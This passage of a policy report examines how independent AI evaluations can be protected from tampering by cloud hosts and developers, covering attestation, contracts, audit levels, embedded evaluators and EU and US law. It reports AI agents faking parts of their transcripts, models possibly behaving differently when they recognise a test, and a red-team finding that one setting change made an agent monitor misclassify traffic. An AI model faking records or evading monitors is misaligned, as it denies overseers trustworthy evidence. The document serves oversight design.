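A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. The party that runs the model first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them. It then produces a proof that a model with those weights gave a certain reply to a certain prompt. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model again. A host with physical access to the machine could stop it from producing the proof, but couldn't forge one by reading the memory, because the proof doesn't depend on a secret key inside the processor.

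The obstacle is the amount of computation these proofs require. Even the slow Cambridge prototype would write 2,000 tokens in about 18 minutes, and a protected GPU would need seconds. Karvonen and colleagues cite 18 days for proving a reply of that length from a somewhat larger model. Bicakci concludes that such proofs still require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters and regards them as a medium- to long-term alternative.

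A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct, but the machine that produces it has to read the prompt, so a developer who runs that machine sees every test question. A TEE is meant to hide the questions from the machine's owner as well. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't decrypt, could in principle hide them without special hardware, but Bicakci considers it several orders of magnitude too slow for language models.

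For now, an evaluator could run the full test in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and use proofs only for small calculations, such as adding up the final score from signed results. The proof would confirm the arithmetic but not the individual results.

### What attestation leaves open

A host can still switch off the machine, delay its network traffic or refuse to start it. Schnabl and colleagues explicitly exclude such denial of service from the attacks their system should resist. A host can also slow a TEE down enough to cause timeouts. It can't read the score inside the TEE before deciding whether to block it, but it could stop a test it expected to go badly. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE publishes a report when it starts, so the log would show an audit that began and never finished. But that report doesn't identify the model, so readers might not know whose audit had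 stopped.

Approved code can also be wrong. If an evaluator had run Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a TEE, the hardware would still have certified the grader that passed wrong answers. Bicakci similarly argues that attestation can prove which model and scoring rules an agency used on grant applications, but not that the decision was fair. Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find, because outsiders see only the hash of a private test. Someone other than the evaluator, such as the regulator in the Cambridge design, needs to read the code.

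Attestation rules out a swapped model by checking that the hashes match. A model with identical weights could still behave differently if something in the prompt suggested an evaluation, much as Volkswagen's software did during emissions tests.

In agent tests, much of what matters may happen outside the TEE. The Cambridge prototype asked questions and collected replies, without tools. In an agent test, the harness may run in a TEE while the model sits behind a developer's endpoint, the commands run in a rented sandbox, and a second company's model grades the answers. The harness's attestation report covers none of these. A host that controls the sandbox could return a false output, and the harness would record it as received.

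The evaluator could require each part to run in its own TEE and have the harness check each part's attestation report before sending it anything. This is possible for a model endpoint, but harder for a sandbox that needs to download software from the internet, since the websites it contacts won't provide reports.

Putting the sandbox in a TEE also makes containment harder. The host's records of which programs ran can expose a model that fakes its own transcript, but a TEE hides those programs from the host. The host would still see which addresses the sandbox contacted and could cut the connection, but it would know less about why the sandbox contacted them. An evaluator that wants to keep the host out therefore has to monitor the sandbox from inside and send the records to a machine the model can't reach.

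## Separation by contract, ownership and organisation

Encryption and attestation limit what a host's staff can read, while contracts settle who owns the account, who keeps the logs and who may stop a test. An evaluator can negotiate these powers before the first run and divide them among different organizations, so that interfering with a test would require help from more than one of them. The table shows one way to divide seven powers when the developer runs the model's endpoint and a cloud company hosts the sandbox.

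| Power | Who should hold it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | Evaluator | The account's owner can change settings, read stored files and close it |
| Encryption keys | Evaluator for the test, developer for the weights | Each side controls access to its own secrets |
| Test materials | Evaluator, with a hash lodged elsewhere | Others can confirm that the evaluator did not change the test after seeing the results |
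| Egress rules | Evaluator writes them, host confirms them in writing | A misunderstanding comes to light before the test |
| Logs | Evaluator and host each keep one and send copies elsewhere | Neither can rewrite both records |
| Stop control | Either can stop a run, both must agree to restart it | A model that has reached the internet can do damage while two companies confer |
| Right to publish | Evaluator, with narrow redactions for the developer | The developer can protect secrets but can't bury a finding |

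Stopping a run can also hide a bad result, so whoever stops one should record the reason, and the evaluator should report every unfinished run. OpenAI held all seven powers when it tested its own models on its own machines before the Hugging Face attack.

### A run that no one can both change and approve

Suppose a nonprofit tests how well a private model repairs 200 faulty programs. The nonprofit runs the harness on its own server, a cloud company hosts the sandboxes, and the developer runs the model's endpoint. A university with no ties to any of them keeps the records.

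Before the test, the evaluator sends the university a hash of the tasks and grading code, a list of the 200 planned runs, the limits on time and memory, and the addresses the sandboxes may contact. The cloud company agrees to send its network logs and each sandbox's start and stop times directly to the university, so the evaluator can't edit them. The developer agrees to send a hash of every request it receives and every reply it returns.

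During the test, the harness sends the university the latest value of its hash chain every minute. Afterwards, the evaluator hands over the full log. The university checks that all 200 runs appear, that the log reproduces the chain, that the replies match the developer's hashes and that no sandbox contacted a forbidden address. It then regrades 59 of the 200 results, chosen at random. If someone had altered 10 results, the university would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one. If everything agrees, it signs the record.

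The evaluator, the cloud company and the developer can each change part of a run, but none of them can sign. Signing is left to the university, which can refuse but can't change the harness, the sandboxes or the endpoint. If the evaluator deleted a run it disliked, the list of planned runs would show that one was missing. If the developer later claimed that the evaluator had invented a dangerous reply, the developer's own hash would show whether the claim was true.

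This arrangement would not detect a cloud company altering a command's output before the harness received it, or a developer serving a different model throughout. The evaluator would need separate checks for both. The division would also be nominal if the university stored its copies with the same cloud company.

The arrangement mainly requires the university's time and the developer's cooperation. The university also sees the answer key when it regrades the work, so the evaluator has to trust it with the test. A developer might refuse to supply hashes, but the arrangement would still protect the evaluator's log.

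### Whether independence rules reach free computing

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce describes as a network of independent evaluation organizations (*AI Evaluator Forum*), has written a standard called AEF-1. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. They report that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and bars payment that depends on the result. They also want auditors to hold no direct stake in the companies they assess, avoid relying heavily on one client and keep auditing separate from consulting. They write that requirements like these feature prominently in AEF-1.

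The forum has since set minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. According to the summary in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), evaluators must keep full editorial control and disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They must also avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, and payments or other rewards that depend on the outcome.

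Free use of a model is a benefit from the company under test, so a rule on disclosing financial dependence should cover it if the evaluator relies on it. The ban on rewards that depend on the outcome is less helpful, because a developer is unlikely to write such a condition into a grant of credits but can decline to renew the grant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may believe its future work or access depends on favourable findings even if its fee does not.

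The conditions that the two papers describe don't mention compute suppliers that own part of a developer. If Microsoft gave an evaluator free time on Azure to test an OpenAI model, for example, the gift would come from a part-owner of OpenAI, not from OpenAI itself. A broad reading of "conflict of interest" would cover this arrangement, but evaluators might reasonably read the term more narrowly. It would be clearer to require every report to state which companies hosted the test, any stake they hold in the developer and the value of any free computing.

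METR already discloses part of this, saying that donations fund it and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided "access and tokens" (credits for using a model), which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The credits therefore support some of METR's general work as well as particular tests. One of these companies, Amazon, also owns AWS, a large cloud provider.

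Such gifts can be large compared with an evaluator's budget. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues write that in other kinds of auditing, a client typically threatens independence when it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If an AI standard counted credits as fees, $400,000 would reach the 10% mark for any evaluator with an income of $4 million or less. But an evaluator that refused all credits would have to buy the same access with donations or run fewer tests, and results from a small sample can also mislead readers.

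### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Independence is one part of the scale. An audit at a higher level takes longer, uses more private information and relies less on the company's word. Their cost figures are estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
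|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an endpoint; some private documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas the auditors did not sample | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
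| 4, very high | Continuous | Level 3 access plus hardware checks and inspections | Evasion techniques that the designers did not foresee | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests and use statistical signatures to check that the model they audited is the one the public gets.

Level 3 gives auditors the authority to examine any system or decision, but Brundage and colleagues assume that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. This is a serious gap if the developer owns the runtime. Suppose the auditors use records of processor time to check that the developer has trained no secret models. If the developer's software writes those records, someone who controls it could leave out a training run, and the auditors could inspect everything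 they were shown without finding it.

A model might do the same without help from anyone at the company. In an October 2026 post, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because the systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An early example is the Hugging Face incident, in which agents faked parts of their transcripts.

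Level 4 is meant to avoid assuming that monitoring works. Auditors would use hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering, make unannounced inspections and attack their own verification tools. Several teams with no shared dependencies would check the results. Taken strictly, this would stop any two teams from using the same cloud company, sandbox supplier or make of processor. Few evaluators could meet that condition today, since a sandbox supplier may rent from many clouds and much attestation for graphics processors depends on Nvidia.

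In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The physical attacks on trusted execution environments make late 2027 look optimistic for level 4, because a developer that owns the building could forge an attestation report. Destroying sample chips and visiting without notice would help, but the equipment used in the attacks cost under $1,000, and a developer could remove it before an inspector arrived.

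Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They require payment from a source other than the audited company only at level 3. Even in a three-week audit at level 1, an evaluator can reduce its dependence on the host by keeping its log on its own server, which costs much less than moving up a level.

### Evaluators inside the developer

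Many risks depend on a developer's internal systems, which an outsider can't test through an endpoint. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the software that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, changing one setting made the software misclassify an agent's traffic, which made the software much less likely to check that traffic. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

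In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host outside evaluators permanently and give them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its own risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on October 15. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may object to these redactions publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

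Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a lack of critical reports from them would be weak evidence that they had found nothing wrong. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was still at an early stage of its work with Anthropic and had more limited access than METR.

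These terms followed a dispute over publication. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, because they were worried about their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The right to publish is probably the most valuable thing METR gained, because Anthropic holds most of the other powers. Anthropic owns the laptops, runs the network and keeps the logs.

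Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on it. Evaluators who work on its laptops do depend on it operationally. The European Central Bank's inspectors also use workstations that the inspected bank provides, as Charnock and colleagues note. But a bank can't choose its inspectors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and, while the arrangement is voluntary, can presumably end it.

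Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers log what embedded evaluators do and screen material before it leaves the building, but warn that too much control over evaluators' notes could undermine independence. They also propose that developers label evaluators' test traffic so that security staff can filter out false alerts, but software could use the same label to treat the tests differently. It would be safer to give one or two security officers a list of planned tests to consult after an alert.

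Long stays can also make evaluators reluctant to criticize people they see every day. Charnock et al. recommend that colleagues outside the embedded team periodically review its findings. This may be difficult at Anthropic, where, according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. METR could appoint a reviewer who has no other dealings with Anthropic and accepts the same confidentiality rules.

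The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews are especially useful because a conversation away from company devices is one of the few sources of evidence that doesn't pass through the developer's machines.

### The security case for keeping the weights in place

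Developers have a good reason not to send a model's weights to an evaluator's computers. Anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says assessors should get only the information they need and should show that they can protect it before they receive it. Charnock and colleagues warn that even with remote access, an intruder who stole an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy weights, remove safety controls or insert hidden flaws, depending on how deep the access went. They argue that evaluators can safely see more if they work in the developer's offices on managed devices.

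This is a strong argument for keeping the weights on the developer's machines, but not for keeping everything else there. The harness, answer key, grader and log contain no weights, so the evaluator can host them elsewhere. The sandbox can usually move too, although a developer may want it close by when the model being tested has strong hacking skills. Evaluators need to enter the developer's systems mainly when they are studying those systems or the model's internal workings.

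The developer would still see the prompts that reach its endpoint. A 2026 test of Google's Gemini tried to solve that problem as well. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, the auditing organization where Brundage works, tested Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, and that AVERI could not see Google's own assets. The method combined hardware attestation with redactions to the code. Google was still part of the chain of trust, so the result depended partly on its honesty. The test nevertheless went further than the trials Brundage and colleagues described in January, which used similar technology only on small systems that were not in production.

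### Remedies for common ownership

When a host and a developer share an owner, the evaluator's cheapest protection is its own cloud account. If the developer opened the account, its staff may be able to read the files or change the settings without the host's help. A separate account prevents this, but the host still controls the hypervisor. The evaluator also loses any credits attached to the developer's account, and the host's abuse filter may suspend an authorized hacking test.

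A cloud company can put a firewall between business units, a rule that keeps the people who manage its stake in a developer from learning which customers are testing that developer's models. This makes it less likely that one person has the knowledge, the motive and the means to interfere. In the earlier invented example, there was a 50% chance that someone at the host knew about the test and a 2% chance of tampering. If a firewall cut the chance of knowledge to 5%, the chance of tampering would fall to 0.2%. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a firewall works, and senior executives oversee both units. A firewall can also slow the response to an emergency if the security staff who see an alert don't know about the test, so the company should exempt a named security contact.

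Exit and portability rights are meant to protect an evaluator when its supplier is bought, as happened in 2026. A contract could require the supplier to announce a change of owner, let the evaluator leave without penalty, and return its sandbox images and complete logs in a format another supplier can use. An evaluator that uses a hosted sandbox has to negotiate these rights, but one that relies on open-source software such as Promptfoo already has much of this protection because it can keep using the old version.

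Changing hosts costs an evaluator money and can also distort its results. Resource limits alone moved Anthropic's coding score by 6 percentage points, so an evaluator could mistake the effect of the new machines for a change in the models. It would have to rerun some older models on the new host to keep its results comparable. It could limit the disruption by running a small part of every test on a second host from the start.

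None of this helps with a fault that nobody notices until after publication. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests went undetected for about three months. A contract can require a host to tell the evaluator if it later discovers that a setting was wrong during a test. The evaluator could then correct its report, provided it had recorded which machines, limits and egress rules applied to each run. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audits, under which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and lapse or go back for review when one of them changed. Hosts would have to keep configuration records for longer, and their lawyers may worry that a notice amounts to an admission of fault. Hosts might accept the duty more easily if it lasted for a fixed period, such as two years, and came with a promise not to claim damages for honest mistakes.

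Pooled funding changes who pays. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to convene its founding members and supply the first money for their proposed fund. This would be quick, since the forum already exists, but it would keep the developers' industry body involved in the funding. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting funds and distributing them as separate matters, and it would make sense for separate bodies to handle each. In the Gujarat experiment, the factories didn't choose the auditors paid by the central fund.

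The fund could also buy computing from a host with no stake in the developer under test, so evaluators would not need free credits. The cost looks manageable, since one level 2 audit of each of the six companies that signed the White House agreement would cost about $6 million or more by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The drawbacks are delay, administration and the power the fund's managers would gain over evaluators.

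Governments could go further and own the machines. Brundage and colleagues point to test environments that regulators run for food, medical devices and car emissions. A public facility for AI could run the harness, sandboxes and logs for any approved evaluator, including those that can't afford their own. This would widen the field, which research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found to be fragmented and concentrated in well-resourced places. A facility shared by several countries might also be less open to pressure from any one of them. The international network described in NAAIMES (2026) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, that already cooperate on evaluation methods.

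Public ownership would replace a commercial host with a government, which may want its own country's developers to do well or may be a large customer of the model under test. The government would also have to keep buying expensive processors, and developers would probably refuse to install their weights in a public facility until it could protect them at least as well as the developers do. If a developer kept the weights, it could still recognize requests from the public facility and answer them differently.

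## Laws that protect an evaluation from its host

An evaluator gets good contract terms only if the developer and the host agree to them, but a law can impose terms they would refuse. In August 2026 the European Union gave one evaluator, the European Commission, strong powers over developers. Illinois and California have also passed laws on outside audits. These measures place duties on developers and evaluators, but hardly any on a cloud company that only rents out machines.

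### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to check whether a developer has followed the law or to investigate systemic risks (dangers that could affect society as a whole). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out the procedure. The Commission adopts a decision specifying what access the developer must provide, on what terms and by when. It can then run the tests itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The duty to provide access falls on the "provider", meaning the company that puts the model on the market, not the cloud company that houses it.

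The access can include the model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It can also include everything the developer's employees can access. By comparison, Anthropic's voluntary arrangement with METR excludes the model's architecture.

If the Commission had the weights, it could replay a private model's answers on a trusted copy, which most evaluators can't do. If its experts had access to the hosting machines, they could also see which files the endpoint had loaded. But the developer would still administer those machines and could in principle prepare them before the experts arrived.

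The Commission's decision can also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (how many requests the endpoint handles in a given time). If a task needs 40 requests and has a one-hour limit, waiting takes up 20 minutes when each reply takes 30 seconds, and the whole hour when each takes 90 seconds. Low throughput reduces the number of runs. A thousand such runs need 40,000 requests, which take about 67 hours at ten requests a minute and about 28 days at one a minute.

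Developers must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". This requirement would probably cover a rate limit the Commission had not foreseen. A developer that refuses access risks a fine. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) puts the maximum under the Act at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

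Only the Commission and its experts can use these powers, so METR or a university can't invoke them for its own tests. If a developer rents the machines that run the endpoint, it has to arrange the Commission's access with the cloud company, because the regulation places no duty on the cloud company. The regulation also doesn't cover a sandbox that the Commission rents for an agent test, so the Commission would have to protect that part of the test by contract, like any other evaluator.

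### Whether a developer may log the test

A developer that records an evaluation can train on the questions or learn the findings early. Under its March 2026 draft, the Commission could have required a developer "to disable and remove any logging measures" that could track the Commission's access, PPC Land reported. The final text keeps this power but drops "and remove". Both versions limit the power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer may therefore have to switch off its logging during a test, but it can leave the logging software installed and turn it back on afterwards.

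The public consultation on the draft ran from March 12 to April 9. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) gave the views of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Uuk supported the logging power because a developer that could watch the Commission's tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

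CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, asked the Commission to delete the power. It argued that developers need logs to notice intruders, and that the AI Act itself requires them to keep their riskiest models secure. Switching logs off could also break data protection, cybersecurity or financial regulations. It proposed confidentiality commitments and controlled test environments instead.

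The security argument is strongest for hacking tests, since a developer with no logs would not get early alerts like those OpenAI received before the Hugging Face attack. But an evaluator mainly needs the developer not to keep the prompts and replies, while security staff mainly need to know which programs ran and what connections they opened. The final wording would allow the Commission to turn off logging of prompts and replies but keep logs of programs and connections. The Commission could also keep the prompts itself and hand over the relevant ones after an incident.

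A developer might keep logging after being ordered to stop. The Commission's experts could check the logging settings through their access to the hosting machines, which an evaluator with only an endpoint can't do. A cloud company that owns the machines would still have its own records of when they were busy and how much data they sent.

### Which requests the Commission accepted

The table compares other requests from the consultation with the final text.

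| Issue | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | CCIA Europe: use the endpoint by default and go deeper only as a last resort | Access must suit the evaluation's objectives, but no method comes first |
| Real-time data | CCIA Europe: drop the rule or consult the developer on how to share data | Commission may invite the developer to propose methods |
| Objections to experts | CCIA Europe: give developers a formal right to object | Developers may submit reasoned observations; Commission decides |
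| Computing access | Uuk: count it when judging an expert's independence | Not mentioned by name |
| Declarations of interest | Uuk: make them compulsory and public, covering three years | Compulsory, with no stated period or duty to publish |
| Loss of independence | Uuk: require the Commission to end the appointment | Commission may end it |
| Later employment | Uuk: bar experts from working for developers for 12 months | No such bar |

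CCIA Europe called the access powers "clearly disproportionate". It pointed out that the AI Act mentions access through an endpoint "or further appropriate technical means and tools", and argued that employee-level access went far beyond similar EU rules and put trade secrets at risk. Uuk replied, in effect, that some systemic risks don't show up in tests through an endpoint. The Commission added the condition that access must suit the objectives of the evaluation, but it did not accept CCIA Europe's main point and made clear that employee-level access is not the upper limit.

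Developers can still use the new condition to dispute requests for access. A test for model substitution might justify access to the weights and hosting machines, but a test of medical knowledge probably wouldn't.

The draft's independence rules covered shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. Uuk objected that they left out research funding, "computing access arrangements" and seats on advisory boards. The final text doesn't list any of these, but its broader rules may cover free computing. The Commission now has to consider contracts with any developer, not only the one under evaluation, over at least 12 months. An agreement to supply free credits would often be such a contract.

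This change also covers some cloud companies, perhaps unintentionally. Google and Microsoft both make general-purpose models and rent out machines, so an expert who rents a server from either has a contract with a developer. The Commission has to take that contract into account but doesn't have to reject the expert. The rule on contracts wouldn't cover a sandbox supplier that makes no models, even if a developer owned part of it.

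Each expert must also declare interests as described in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act. The declaration covers any interest that people might reasonably think compromises the expert's independence. Free credits from the developer should count, and so should free machines from a company that owns a large share of the developer. Panel members' declarations are published, but the new regulation doesn't extend this to other experts, so outsiders may never learn who supplied an expert's computing. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, also relies on disclosure but applies only to evaluators who adopt it.

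### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Outside evaluators can't use the Commission's powers, but some developers have promised them similar protection. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) agree not to undermine outside evaluations by "storing and/or analysing inputs and/or outputs from test runs" unless the evaluators expressly permit it. According to PPC Land, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the Code and Meta declined.

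Because the promise covers analysis as well as storage, a developer would seem to need permission even to run an automatic misuse filter on an evaluator's prompts. But the promise doesn't mention account names, times or the volume of requests, which are enough to reveal that an evaluation is under way. A developer could also ask for permission to store the prompts when it negotiates access, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill might find it hard to refuse.

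Evaluators can share useful information without opening all their records. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that outside organizations gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could reproduce them. Anthropic could then investigate the problems, while the evaluators decided what to disclose.

The Code also commits developers to providing enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. This is hard to reconcile with its definition of an independent evaluator, which excludes any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer or its subsidiaries or associates. Presumably an evaluator may accept computing for one test but not computing that keeps it in business, though the definition does not specify where acceptable support ends.

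The word "associates" may also leave out Microsoft, an important host. In accounting, a company's associate is usually a business that it owns 20% or more of but does not control. In that sense, OpenAI is an associate of Microsoft, but Microsoft is not an associate of OpenAI. An evaluator that depended on Microsoft's cloud might therefore still count as independent when testing an OpenAI model.

Microsoft has signed the Code, but that probably doesn't fill this gap. The Code deals with evaluations of a signatory's own models, so the promise not to store test data doesn't clearly apply when Microsoft hosts a test of another company's model. The Code also recommends attested trusted execution environments, where appropriate, to protect a developer's unreleased weights. The same hardware could protect an evaluator's answer key, but the Code doesn't call for that.

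### Whether American measures reach the host

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 on July 7, 2026. The audit duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits start in January 2028 at the earliest.

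The Illinois audit differs from a test of a model because, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so. The auditor might well ask who could alter the developer's test results, but a cloud company must hire an auditor only if it is also a large frontier developer. Even then, the audit covers the company's own compliance, not the tests that customers run on its machines.

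On September 9, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about evaluators. One of them, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how organizations can qualify as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law doesn't require any developer to hire one, and it imposes no duties on compute providers.

The agency has to consider whether an applicant depends on the company it assesses, or on that company's affiliates, for its operations or management. This is close to the EU Code's definition, except that it doesn't ban financial dependence. A verifier may take payment at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. American law commonly uses "affiliates" for companies under common control, so a cloud company with a minority stake in the developer might not count as one.

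Free computing will be a harder case for the agency. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of the bill's sponsor, discusses the bill alongside METR's use of free OpenAI credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The agency could treat such a gift as operational dependence, since METR might not have been able to do the analysis without it. It could also decide that one gift for one investigation is harmless if the evaluator discloses it.

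California's other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Like SB 813, it is aimed at the people who do the checking. MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements, and later rules could include terms for hosts.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still, because it is voluntary and creates no legal duty for developers or hosts. Google, which also runs a cloud business, signed it, but the pledge that NPR described is to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. That pledge doesn't bar Google from interfering with a customer's test.

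Cloud companies have to obey general laws on fraud, trade secrets and computer misuse. A host that secretly altered an evaluator's files might well break one of them. But the evaluator would have the same trouble proving it as proving a breach of contract, because these laws don't require the host to keep its logs or hand them over.

### What finance law could contribute

Banks also depend on cloud companies, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, regulates that dependence partly through contracts. A bank that uses a cloud service for a critical or important function must have a contract that lets the bank, its auditor and its supervisor inspect the supplier. The contract must also set measurable performance targets, name the countries where the supplier will process data, and allow a transition period if the bank leaves. These duties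 fall on the bank, but a cloud company that wants banks as customers has to accept the terms.

DORA also lets European financial authorities directly supervise suppliers they designate as critical. They can demand information from these suppliers and inspect their premises. If a supplier doesn't cooperate, the authorities can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day. In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. An AI evaluator may well rent from one of these companies, but DORA gives the evaluator no rights because it isn't a financial firm.

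A law on AI evaluations could copy the contractual method by accepting a test result only if the evaluator's hosting contract guaranteed the machines' performance and gave the evaluator the host's logs, a record of the settings, and notice of any new owner or subcontractor. Such notice would be useful with a supplier like Modal, which rents from many clouds. California might not need a new law, since SB 813 sets only the minimum that the agency must consider, so the agency could add hosting terms to its criteria.

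The method works for banks partly because they spend so much on computing. A cloud company might rather lose a small evaluator as a customer than give it administrator logs. Lawmakers could avoid this by placing the duty directly on large cloud companies, or by requiring developers to pay for a host that accepts the terms.

The right to inspect would need more changes. A bank uses a cloud service for years and can schedule an inspection, but an AI evaluation may be over in a week. DORA also lets a supplier agree to other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect its other customers' rights. An evaluator might then receive a consultant's report on the system's design, like the one AWS commissioned on Nitro, which can't show what happened during a particular test. It would be better for the host to send its logs to a third party while the test is running.

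Exit rights would help an evaluator move its harness, sandbox and logs after a change of owner. The EU's Data Act already gives cloud customers a right to switch suppliers. But an evaluator can't move a private model's endpoint, because only the developer can decide where the weights go. For that part of the test, a right to minimum performance, like the Commission's, is more useful than an exit right.

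DORA also has a different purpose, which is to keep financial services running and their data safe. A cloud company rarely gains from falsifying a bank's records, but a host that owns part of a developer could gain from a better test result, so a law on evaluations would need its own rule about shareholdings. A ban on hosts with any stake would be simple, but it would exclude two of the largest clouds from tests of Claude, because Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. A more practical rule would require the host to disclose its stake and, if the stake exceeded a set size, require the evaluator to repeat a sample of the test elsewhere.
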